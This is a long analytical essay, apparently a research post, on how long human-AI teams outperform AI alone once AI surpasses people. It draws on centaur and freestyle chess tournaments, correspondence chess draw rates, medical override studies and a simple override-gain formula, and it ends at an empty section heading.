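# How long people remain useful once AI is strong: chess, Go, protein structure, hurricane forecasting and AI research

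## What a complementarity period is and how to measure it

Chess programs overtook the best human players sometime between 1997 and 2006, depending on how one counts. Some players teamed up with a program, looking at its suggestions and then choosing the move themselves, because they believed the pair was stronger than the program alone. Chess players call such a human-AI team a centaur. People have since worked alongside very strong programs in Go, protein structure prediction, hurricane forecasting and AI research. In each field, the question is how long a person can still improve a machine's results once it beats every unaided person.

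The complementarity period runs from when AI alone beats the best unaided people until adding a person no longer improves the AI's results. If the period has not yet ended, we can know only its minimum length, and statisticians call the case "censored".

### When the period starts

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Cyborg Periods*, divide the history of a field into stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though at some point AI begins to help a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI together outperform either alone because they have different strengths and weaknesses. In the AI period, people and AI together do about as well as AI alone, and the human contribution is "negligible to negative". In 2023 they placed alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) in the human period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and chess and Go in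 the AI period. They allowed that some fields might never reach the AI period and that others might jump straight to it.

The complementarity period starts later than the cyborg period, which can begin while people are still better than the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which AI alone classified 73% of bird images correctly, people alone 81%, and people with AI 90%. This result falls in the cyborg period but before the complementarity period, because people alone still did better than AI alone. The later start suits a question about strong AI, since people's usefulness is only in doubt once the machine is better than they are.

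The start date can still be hard to fix. For chess, 1997 seems a natural choice, because that year IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The following year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each had a computer as partner (Internet Chess Club, 2025). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) chooses 2006 instead, on the grounds that one match win does not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, above the highest rating any human had reached by then, Kasparov's 2851.

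The two dates are nine years apart. If the period in live chess had ended in 2013 (a year picked only for illustration), it would have lasted sixteen years counted from the earlier date and seven from the later one. The later date also puts the start of the period eight years after the León match. Neither date is wrong, so a length for the chess period means little without its start date.

### When the period ends

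The most direct test is a match between a human-AI team and AI alone. The period is over when the team no longer comes out ahead. The result measures the person's contribution only if both sides have the same program, hardware and time to think; otherwise the team may win only because it had the faster computer. In hurricane forecasting and protein structure prediction, where there is no opponent, one can compare the team's errors with the AI's on the same storms or proteins.

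A comment under Kulveit and Hadshar's post proposes a budget test instead. Suppose someone has $1,000 to spend on a project. In the human period, all of it is best spent on human labour. In the cyborg period, it is best to split the money between human labour and AI, and neither share would drop to zero even if its price changed about tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving a single dollar to a person makes the result worse. The cyborg period therefore ends once the money spent on a person would improve the result more if spent on computing power. Another comment applies the test to chess and offers a guess, not backed by measurement, that extra hardware could already make up for whatever a person adds. The test also depends on prices, so cheaper computing can end the cyborg period even if neither the person nor the program changes.

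The removal test is the most demanding, because it requires output to rise when the person is taken away. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in a 2026 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls this point "supremacy", the last of three thresholds for removing people from AI research. AI reaches it only when the person is a net burden, either because they make bad decisions or because working with them takes too much time and money.

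These tests can give different dates for the same field. An expensive expert who adds a little accuracy still wins the match but may already fail the budget test. An expert who adds nothing and does no harm no longer wins the match, but removing them doesn't change the score, so a removal test that counts only the score might never give an end date. The budget test should generally give the earliest date and the removal test the latest. The match comes closest to the definition, and the other two tests are most useful where nobody has held a match under fair conditions.

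### Why the option to defer does not protect the team

A reader of *Cyborg Periods* objected to the idea that a person could make a machine's results worse. In chess, the reader argued, a team of a person and an engine (a chess program) cannot be weaker than the engine alone, because the person can always play the move the engine suggests.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) note in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that a team which always takes the answer of its more accurate member scores exactly as well as that member. A person who defers to a more accurate AI on every move has therefore stopped contributing, becoming what Cotra calls "pure deadweight", and the complementarity period is over.

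To contribute anything, the person must sometimes override the machine by rejecting its choice and substituting another. Once they start to do this, the guarantee no longer holds. A reply under the same post points out that if the machine's judgment is much better in 99.9% of cases, the person has to recognise the remaining 0.1%, and there may be no reliable way to tell those cases from the rest.

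In experiments, people often fail to do this. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Where AI alone was better than people alone, the combination did worse than AI alone by about half a standard deviation (g = −0.54). One task was to spot fake hotel reviews, with the same set-up as the bird images. AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%, so the participants would have done better by agreeing with the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine, which seems plausible, though their data do not establish it.

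The problem persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. Human-AI teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, the teams did worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.35).

These averages are limited evidence about expert teams, because many of the participants were students or online crowdworkers, and a chess player who has spent years with one engine is in a different position. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is also one counter-example to the averages. People answered 55.5% of its questions correctly alone, and people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself. A person can therefore improve on what the AI does alone, but having the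 option to defer to the AI does not ensure this.

### The override condition

A little algebra shows when overrides pay. Let r be the share of cases in which the person overrides the machine, h the person's accuracy on those cases, and m the accuracy that the machine would have had on the same cases. Let q be the machine's accuracy on all the other cases, where the person lets its answer stand. Then:

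machine's accuracy = r × m + (1 − r) × q

team's accuracy = r × h + (1 − r) × q

The second term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when one subtracts the first line from the second:

**gain = r(h − m)**

Take a player who overrides an engine on 4% of moves. The player's choice is good 60% of the time, and the engine's would have been good 50% of the time. The gain is 0.04 × (0.60 − 0.50), or 0.4 percentage points. Now a new version of the engine comes out, and on those same moves it is right 70% of the time. The same habit now costs the team 0.4 points, although the player has not become any worse. (Here h and m can add up to more than 100% because a chess position often has several good moves.)

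Here m is the machine's accuracy on the overridden cases, not its accuracy overall. An engine that is right on 99% of all moves may be right on only half of the positions that a good player singles out, so a much weaker player can still help by choosing those positions well. But even perfect overrides can only fix the machine's mistakes, so they can add at most one percentage point to the accuracy of a machine that is right 99% of the time. As the machine improves, a person who wants to keep helping has to override less often and choose the cases better, and at r = 0 the person always defers to the machine.

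*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this condition for yes/no decisions. One of the two answers must be right, so h and m add up to 100%, and an override improves accuracy only if it is right more than half the time. The proof assumes that the AI is more accurate than the person and that the final decision never departs from an answer they agree on. Under these assumptions, the team is more accurate than either alone if and only if its overrides are right more often than wrong.

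They also give counts from seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. Putting those counts into the formula gives the following:

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Cases overridden (r) | Overrides that were right (h) | Gain over AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 29% | 45% | −3.0 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 21% | 41% | −3.6 |
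| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 22% | 37% | −5.6 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 16% | 48% | −0.5 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 21% | 60% | +4.3 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 28% | 69% | +10.4 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 15% | 74% | +7.3 |

In the four studies where the AI was clearly stronger than the clinicians, the clinicians' overrides were wrong more often than right, which made the team less accurate than the AI alone. All three gains came in studies where the clinicians alone were slightly ahead of the AI, so a complementarity period could not have started yet. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap".

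Seven studies are not many, though, and the spinal X-ray study used only 12 images. All four studies that showed a loss used simulated AI, whose mistakes may have been harder or easier to notice than a real system's. The loss in the inflammatory-lesion study was also small, with 339 right overrides and 360 wrong ones.

### Reading results in Elo points

Chess results usually come as Elo ratings, on a scale where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will score. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the standard formula. If player A has rating A and player B has rating B, then:

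A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, gives the example of a player rated 1950 facing one rated 1750. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, so the higher-rated player's expected score is 76%. This is the player's expected share of the points, which differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. A player could score 76% over 100 games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins and 48 draws.

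The formula also converts a score into a rating difference, so a centaur that scores 55% against its own engine is about 35 Elo points stronger. Showing that the edge is real takes many games. If half the games end in draws, luck alone moves the score over 100 games by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction (one standard error). An edge of 5 percentage points therefore needs roughly 200 games to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors.

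Ratings also depend on the opponents a player has faced. Engines are rated mostly on games against other engines, so a comparison such as Rybka's 2902 with Kasparov's 2851 is less reliable than it looks.

Draws are the more serious problem. In the tournament games Milvang analysed, the share of draws rose from 22% at an average rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400. If play became so good that a team won 2 games in 100 against its engine and drew the other 98, it would score 51%, which is a lead of 7 Elo points. This is a ceiling effect, where results are so close to the best possible that differences in skill no longer show in the score. A tied match at that level may mean that the person adds nothing, or that they find better moves in positions that would have ended in a draw anyway.

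## Chess teams of people and engines in live play, 1998 to 2017

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in May 1997. Kasparov had narrowly won their first match the year before, and IBM then doubled the machine's processing power. Keene (1997), in *How Kasparov lost*, wrote that the champion had defeated himself by letting the machine's calculating ability awe him. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that in 2003 he tied two matches against programs running on servers that anyone could buy, with one win each and several draws. In his view, the machines had become too strong by about 2004 for such duels to be interesting. That date lies between the two possible start dates for the complementarity period, 1997 and 2006.

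The 1998 match in León was Kasparov's idea, and he called the format Advanced Chess. Each player had a PC with an engine of his choice and a database of a few million games. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov thought the engines took away his main advantage by catching both players' tactical mistakes, and that neither player had much time to consult his machine. Luck could also explain part of the change, since the matches were short. Because both players had engines, the match could not show whether a player with an engine was stronger than an engine alone.

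### The 2005 tournament and Kasparov's claim about process

Freestyle chess let anyone compete with the help of engines. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, called PAL/CSS after the group and the German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele*, which helped run them. Entrants played on an internet server and could use any engines, databases and human helpers they liked. They could also let an engine play by itself, so the field included both engine-only entries and teams of people and engines.

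In the first tournament each side had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer that the sponsor was developing, took part. Neither reached the quarter-finals, though many had expected Hydra to win easily. The machine with 16 processors played alone and scored 3.5 out of 8, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The one with 32 processors had some human help and scored 4, though its operators had installed that version only two days earlier and had not fully tested it. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, and ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess-playing entity on the planet.

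Four days later two amateurs from New Hampshire won the tournament. Steven Cramton had a US rating of 1685 and Zackary Stephen one just under 1400, both ordinary club ratings. Playing as "ZackS", they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2½ to 1½ in the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that Dobrov had computers too, and a colleague rated above 2600.

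Kasparov's conclusion from this became famous. He wrote that weak players with machines and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that they had also beaten strong players with machines and a worse process.

The second half of the claim fits the final, where both sides were teams. The first half has much less evidence behind it. The best engine-only entry was Dieb Fritz, a four-processor server running versions of Fritz and Shredder, the two engines that ZackS mainly used. It scored 5 out of 8 in the main event, level with several teams and ahead of both Hydras, then lost its quarter-final to a grandmaster, Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a slower computer. That match was the event's closest test of a team against an engine alone, and it lasted four games at most before any tie-break.

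ZackS's later results also suggest that their 2005 victory owed something to luck as well as to their method. If their method had been far better than everyone else's, they should have kept winning. Two years later they finished 54th out of 112 in the main event of the sixth tournament. A freestyle rating list from that summer ranked them 33rd of 118 regular entrants, with a score of 57.7% from 65 games. They were therefore better than the average entrant, as one would expect from their method. Cramton did qualify for the final of the eighth tournament, playing under a different name, as ChessBase noted.

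### What the person did

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Before a game they chose an opening to suit the opponent. In the third game of the final they switched to a line that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of engine games, and on move 16 they played a pawn advance that he had found in an old correspondence game. Standard opening books listed the position as fine for Black because White usually retreated a bishop instead. By then ZackS had gained two minutes from the seconds added for each move, while Dobrov had used about six minutes. ZackS used the extra time later, when the position became difficult.

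During the game they decided which engine to trust. They usually picked three candidate moves or fewer, based on experience or agreement among the engines. Each player then examined different candidates, and they compared the best lines in Shredder and Fritz. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to evaluate badly. On move 23 of the same game, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but they instead played a queen move that would force Dobrov's queen off a good square, and they went on to win.

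A person could also direct the engine's search. An engine looks only so many moves ahead, and anything beyond this "horizon" does not affect its choice. A person could extend the search by entering moves by hand, and a game from the 2014 event shows how much this could help. Erdogan Günes had two moves that his engines rated about equal, a rook move leading to a drawn ending and a queen check. He trusted the evaluations instead of exploring further by hand, played the rook move and drew. The check would have won, but only because of a rook sacrifice that paid off about ten moves later. In tests after the game, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rate the check above the rook move, and the engine Stockfish took three. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in half a minute.

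The last part of the job was managing the clock. In the final of the sixth tournament, in June 2007, a team called Flyingfatman steered the game out of the opening book (the stored moves an engine plays without calculating) of an engine-only entry, Mission Control. The engine kept moving quickly in a position that needed a long search. It resigned after move 26, when it had searched far enough to find a sacrifice that decided the game. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, estimates that the sacrifice was still beyond the engine's search two or three moves earlier.

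Having a person operate the engines also has drawbacks, which Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who directed freestyle tournaments, listed in 2014. People lose time operating the programs and make mistakes entering moves. An engine playing alone can calculate without interruption on its opponent's time and reply at once if it predicted the move correctly. Comparing engines also helps only when there are several good ones that differ. Nickel thought comparison had helped less between 2007 and 2010, when the engine Rybka was far ahead of the rest.

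Little of this work requires great skill at ordinary chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, tested whether such skill helped. They compared the results of 112 players who had entered centaur or engine tournaments up to 2017 across three formats: ordinary chess, centaur chess, and engine chess, where people only choose and set up the program. In ordinary chess, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. The same difference in rating had almost no effect in 905 centaur games. A player's earlier record in centaur chess did predict wins there, with a similarly large step up (one standard deviation) adding 7.6 percentage points to the chance of winning. Players who had used more different engines also lost less often.

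This supports Kasparov's view that handling the machine well is a separate skill. It is weaker evidence that the skill lies in the person, because a player's earlier record also reflects their hardware and opening book, and the study did not control for hardware. The study shows which teams beat other entrants but does not compare teams with engines. Some teams could keep beating others long after even the best team had stopped playing better than an engine alone.

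### Engine-only entries catch up, 2006 to 2008

The first tournament's results made the teams look stronger than later results did. The second tournament, in 2006, used a faster time limit, and four engine-only entries reached the final. A team that relied on Hydra won. For the third tournament, the organisers went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds, expressly to give people more time for analysis.

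By the sixth Freestyle tournament, about half the participants let their engines play automatically. Mission Control, the engine Rybka running on 32 processors, won the main event with 6.5 points out of 8. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, counted five engine-only players among the ten qualifiers, about what one would expect if adding a person made no difference.

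The final went better for people. Nickel reported that centaurs took the first four places and Mission Control came sixth with 4 out of 9. Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's author, won as a team with his wife Iweta, an international master who supplied their main opening. But one of the four centaurs, Klosterfrau, left seven of its nine games to its engine and still finished only half a point behind the winners.

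Finalists knew whom they would play and could prepare for each opponent, whereas the main event paired entrants at short notice. Nickel looked back on all eight tournaments and judged that teams had been stronger overall, with a larger lead in finals of this kind. If that is right, much of what people added came from their preparation before the game.

### Regan's comparison of freestyle and engine-only play

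Tournament standings reflect hardware and luck as well as skill. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (University at Buffalo, 2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan instead measured the quality of the moves. He had used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate them in an earlier version of the work. Many freestyle players had relied on Rybka, so their moves might have scored well for that reason alone. Regan therefore repeated the analysis with Stockfish 4, a newer engine. When the tournaments took place, only an ancestor of Stockfish existed, under another name.

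He compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments, each covering at least 100 moves, with 849 engine-only performances from the same years. Half of the engine-only performances came from computer championships and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests and rates engines. Because the two sets are nearly the same size, each should fill about half of any top list if they are equally good.

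Freestyle did far better than break even on move matching, the share of moves that were also Stockfish's first choice, taking 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. It fell just short of breaking even on average error, the average amount by which a move worsened the position in Stockfish's evaluation. Scaling the errors to allow for lopsided positions, where players tend to be less exact, did not change this result.

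A high matching score shows that someone often picks the same move as a strong later engine, but not necessarily that they play better. When two moves are equally good, choosing the one Stockfish ranks lower counts as a miss even though the move is no worse. A team that consults several engines and plays the consensus move may also match another engine more often than any single engine would, even if its moves are no better.

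Average error is more closely tied to who wins, since it measures how much a player gives away, and the teams did less well on it. Regan attributed their shortfall to the CEGT matches, in which the engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle players had between 60 and 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. Stockfish, which was used to measure the errors, also rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, so it could count a good move as an error if a team had seen further ahead. Regan argued that quick evaluations can still rank overall quality, which seems fair for large differences, but the difference here was small.

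A more basic problem is that the study compares freestyle tournaments with computer tournaments, rather than teams with engines. Its 850 freestyle performances cover the entire PAL/CSS series, and many of those entries were engines playing by themselves. The study could understate what people added, because the engine-only entries dilute the freestyle side, or overstate it, if some of the best freestyle performances came from machines like Mission Control. I would give the average-error result more weight than the matching result, and that result makes a large human contribution by 2008 unlikely.

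### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The best direct evidence comes from a tournament on the InfinityChess server in 2014, with 30 invited players, 29 rounds, and 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round players chose whether to play as a centaur or to let an engine play alone. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine usually did, three did so occasionally, and two relied on engines throughout. After 18 rounds, Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between teams and engines. The teams led by 53.5 to 42.5. Nickel's counts allow several breakdowns:

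| Games | Team wins | Draws | Team losses | Team score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 55.7% | +40 |
| Team had White (54) | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% | +106 |
| Team had Black (42) | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% | −42 |
| Against the engine Cryptic (30) | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Against all other engines (66) | 20 | 37 | 9 | 58.3% | +58 |

A lead of 40 Elo points would be a real advantage, but 96 games are too few to establish it. Treating the games as independent gives a 95% interval of about −3 to +84 Elo. The true interval is probably wider, because the same players and opening lines recur.

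The teams also played White, which moves first, more often than their opponents did. Weighting the two colours equally reduces their lead to about 31 points. Nickel noticed that the teams' advantage came almost entirely from their games with White, and he concluded that they were mainly exploiting good openings. When a team gained no advantage from the opening, its lead nearly disappeared.

Cryptic, a private engine, ran on two machines with 16 and 20 processor cores, when most players had four or six cores per computer. It scored exactly even over thirty games. That is too few games to prove that the hardware made the difference, but the result is what one would expect if extra computing power could replace the person. In that case the period had already ended by the budget test, at least for anyone who could afford such a machine. Centaurs could also run several computers at once, and most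 players had two, so some of the teams' lead over the ordinary engines may have come from hardware.

Anson Williams of England and his helpers, playing as Intagrand, won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points from 29 games, a point ahead of the second-placed player (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Both had led after 18 rounds. Complete results for teams against engines would settle part of the question, but the published final table doesn't separate teams from engines playing alone.

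Juan Molina, who finished sixth, searched the games afterwards for blunders. His *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) lists 15 games that were decided by a slip, a bug or a needless resignation. In seven of them a player had entered the wrong move, for instance by dropping a piece on the wrong square. An engine playing automatically does not make that mistake, so it is a disadvantage of having a person in the team. About two-thirds of the 435 games were drawn, so the 15 make up roughly a tenth of the decisive ones.

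### A grandmaster with an older engine

In July 2014 the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5 with help from another engine, Rybka 3. Stockfish 5 was rated 3290, while Rybka 3, released in 2008, was rated about 3050. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and Stockfish played without an opening book. Naroditsky lost three games and drew one (Naroditsky 2014, *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*).

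A gap of 240 Elo points gives the weaker side an expected score of 20%, or 0.8 points from four games. Naroditsky and Rybka scored 0.5. Four games are too few to show whether he helped or hurt Rybka's play, but he clearly did not make up for six years of progress in engines.

His notes record when he followed Rybka and when he did not. In the first game he blindly played its top suggestion and lost a pawn for nothing. In the second he held a solid, closed position for more than 50 moves, grew tired, and then quickly played a losing pawn move that Rybka briefly ranked first. In the third Rybka recommended the right knight exchange, but he rejected it to avoid opening a file near his king. His most successful override came in the fourth game, when he went against Rybka's advice and chose an opening he knew well. The position became completely blocked, and Stockfish kept rating its own side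 as better while shuffling its pieces for 50 moves until the game was drawn. So a grandmaster still understood one type of position better than a top engine. He could not reach such positions often enough to make up for what he lost through his other decisions.

The two sides had different engines, so the match does not measure the complementarity period. The relevant match would have been Naroditsky with Stockfish 5 against Stockfish 5 alone, which a reader suggested in the comments under his article.

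### The 2017 Ultimate Challenge

InfinityChess held another large tournament in 2017, the Ultimate Challenge, with $20,000 in prizes. Molina, writing under his playing name, published a table of performances after 20 rounds (Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*). Among entrants who had played most of the rounds, two engine-only entries had the highest performance ratings, 2600 and 2594, followed by three teams at 2589, 2588 and 2587. With 20 games each and nine in ten drawn, luck alone moves such a rating by about 25 points, so the order doesn't show which entrants were stronger.

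Across the whole table, players made 425 appearances as centaurs and scored 209.5 points, or 49.3%. Games between two centaurs always average 50%, so the centaurs must have scored slightly less than half against the engines. Three weak entrants account for the entire deficit. Without them the centaurs' score rises to 50.9%, though dropping the weak teams while keeping the weak engines favors the centaurs a bit. Either way, the centaurs no longer had the lead they held in 2014.

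These figures are rough. Molina relied on the server's labels for who had played as a centaur, and he found and corrected eight mistakes in them. He also counted wins that came from a mouse slip or a lost connection as draws, unless the winner already stood clearly better. Without this change to the results, the teams might look different, since only people make mouse slips.

Few of the remaining wins depended much on a person finding a better move than the engine. Thomas Zipproth, whose opening book was widely used in the tournament, thought that most of them came from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak players. In the same discussion, Jef Kaan said that he could still play better as a centaur by picking the engine's more aggressive moves when he sensed an attack. Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, agreed that a centaur was still stronger but thought the difference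 too small to matter, and wrote that the choice was by then "more a question of style than one of strength".

The draws make it hard to say who was right. Krakowski and colleagues found that 39% of their players' ordinary games were drawn, compared with 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. By 2017, about 90% of games in this kind of tournament were drawn. With so many draws, a small human contribution would not show up in the results of a tournament this size.

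### When the period ended

The earliest defensible end date for the teams' advantage is 2007, though I think that is too early. An engine-only entry won the main event of the sixth PAL/CSS tournament that year, half the qualifiers were engines, and Regan's error figures for 2005 to 2008 show no lead for freestyle play. Nobody ever tested teams against engines on equal hardware, so someone who requires that proof could also settle on 2007. But teams still did well in the 2007 final, and in 2014 they were probably ahead of engines on ordinary hardware.

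The latest end date is 2017, by which time the lead had disappeared from the results. The most likely end therefore lies between 2014 and 2017. The period then lasted 17 to 20 years if it began with Deep Blue in 1997, or 8 to 11 years if it began with Rybka in 2006. With the early end date of 2007, it would have lasted 10 years from Deep Blue or one year from Rybka.

People may still have been making a small contribution at the end of 2017 without it showing in the scores. The tournaments stopped before anyone could find out, and the InfinityChess server suspended its service. People who wanted to play with engines could still play correspondence chess, which gives them days to think about each move.

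## Correspondence chess, where nearly every game is now drawn

Correspondence players now send their moves through a server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) normally gives them 50 days for every ten moves, and they may use any engine and any database. In ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B*, for example, players also get 45 days of leave a year and can claim a result from a tablebase, a collection of endings with up to seven pieces that computers have solved completely.

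Correspondence chess gives a person the best chance of improving on an engine. Freestyle players lost time on the clock whenever they operated their programs, but that time hardly matters when a player has several days. A person can leave the engines running overnight, enter moves by hand to extend the search far past its horizon, and study every game an opponent has played. But the engine also has those days to search, so a person can no longer win by exploiting mistakes it makes when it moves too fast.

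### What the 32nd world champion added

The American player Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, whose final ran from June 2020 to October 2022. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, says that he proposed plans and the engines checked them. He played 16 games at once, using two servers that together examined nearly 100 million positions a second. In one game he let them run for five days or more on every move.

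His win against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, presented in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), shows what he could still add. After 20 moves each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and six pawns. White's bishop moved on light squares and Black's on dark ones, so neither could attack anything on the other's squares. A 2014 opening book gave only castling for White, which engines of the time preferred because it led to an ending with an extra pawn. But that ending was a draw, because Black could place his pieces on dark squares in front of White's pawns, where White's bishop could never drive them away.

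Edwards instead moved a rook next to Black's, offering to exchange rooks (21.Rb5). Black accepted, and White recaptured with a pawn that no black pawn could then stop. The exchange won no material, and five moves later each side had five pawns. But each side still had a rook as well as a bishop in the ending, so White had a second piece that could attack dark squares. His rook and king eventually captured the pawns that his bishop could not reach, and he won on move 77. The engines had not searched far enough to find any of this when he chose the rook move.

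In 2017 Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, with a bishop move (12.Bd3) that seemed to lose a knight. For days, his engines' analysis also showed the knight being lost. Their evaluation changed only when he entered the next few moves himself, up to a bishop sacrifice on move 16 that exposes Black's king. Edwards had written a book about this type of sacrifice and had prepared the idea before the game began. Lobanov saw the danger two moves too late, avoided the sacrifice and lost anyway. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion in ordinary chess, reached the same position a month after the game ended and chose a different move.

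In both games Edwards knew which line deserved a longer search, and the engine confirmed his judgment once it searched that line. But these are the winner's own examples, and he did not test how the engine's top-ranked moves would have scored. He also attributes his win over the Russian champion partly to the difficulty Russian players had in getting powerful computers.

His 119-move draw with Sergey Osipov in the final is harder to interpret. The pawns had locked together, and Edwards saw a simple win if he could force one black pawn to advance three squares. He forced it forward one square, then gave up the plan because he judged that the next advance would take more than 50 moves, and a game is drawn if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Throughout this phase, the engines gave a dozen or more moves the same evaluation. Edwards saw this as a failure to plan, but he never found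 a win, so the evaluations may have been correct and all those moves may have led to a draw.

A person who chooses among moves that the engine rates as equal taklittle risk, because they are not overriding its evaluation. They can help even if they are no better than the engine at finding good moves, as long as they are better at picking moves that the opponent will answer badly. This stops working once opponents, using their own engines, no longer make mistakes.

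Edwards reached different conclusions in his two articles. In the magazine article he insisted that there was "still a role for humanity". In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* he wrote that everything had changed with engines that use neural networks to evaluate positions, such as Leela and recent versions of Stockfish. He thought people's main remaining hope might be slow manoeuvring of the kind he had tried against Osipov.

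Stephen Ham, then the top-rated American correspondence grandmaster, was already more pessimistic in *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, a 2021 forum discussion named after Stockfish's neural network. He considered human input in top games "99% eliminated", apart from personal preference in choosing openings. Top events had come close to 100% draws before Stockfish adopted a neural network, so he did not blame the networks alone. He also thought the engines were imperfect, because he had seen their evaluations flip back and forth during long searches.

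### How the draws took over

Hans Berliner won the 5th world championship, which ended in 1968, with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards needed only two wins and no losses, plus a tie-break against three players with the same score. In *Correspondence Chess*, Nickel (2015) collected results for several finals and qualifying sections that began between 2010 and 2013. About 82% of their 1,512 finished games were draws. The table shows his figures for the finals alongside figures for two later finals.

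| World championship final | Started | Finished games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26th | 2010 | 135 | 110 | 81.5% |
| 27th | 2011 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 28th (15 games unfinished) | 2013 | 121 | 109 | 90.1% |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 32nd, without the last-placed player | 2020 | 120 | 116 | 96.7% |
| 33rd, up to November 2023 | 2022 | 55 | 55 | 100% |

One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final, which is the only reason it seems to break the trend toward more draws. Only four of the 120 games among the other 16 players had a winner. A contributor to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of the 13 losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, so the player probably lost those games for some reason other than his moves.

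The 100% figure for the 33rd final comes from Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*. It probably overstates the draw rate a little, because players tend to agree draws early and play difficult games for longer. A month later there were nine wins. Another contributor pointed to the death that December of Aleksandr Dronov, the winner of the 27th championship, who was playing in this final. The final ended in August 2025, the same month that ICCF (2025) reported a 13-way tie for first place in another event. In November, Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, put the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments.

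Stronger players draw more often. In the 2021 forum discussion, Molina, the freestyle player who had analysed the 2014 and 2017 tournaments, gave figures for three years of correspondence games. With weak players left out, more than 75% of over 140,000 games were draws. The share reached 90% in the 65,000 games between stronger players and passed 95% for the top thousand or so.

Even a large difference in rating may now have little effect on results. In ICCF's *75yearsBdF /SF 1*, a mid-level event with 13 players, a player rated 2021 drew with one rated 2483 and finished the event with the same score. The Elo formula gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 93% in such a game. This is only one game, and the lower rating may have been out of date, but we would expect this result if good engines made up for most of the difference between players.

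### What the draws prove

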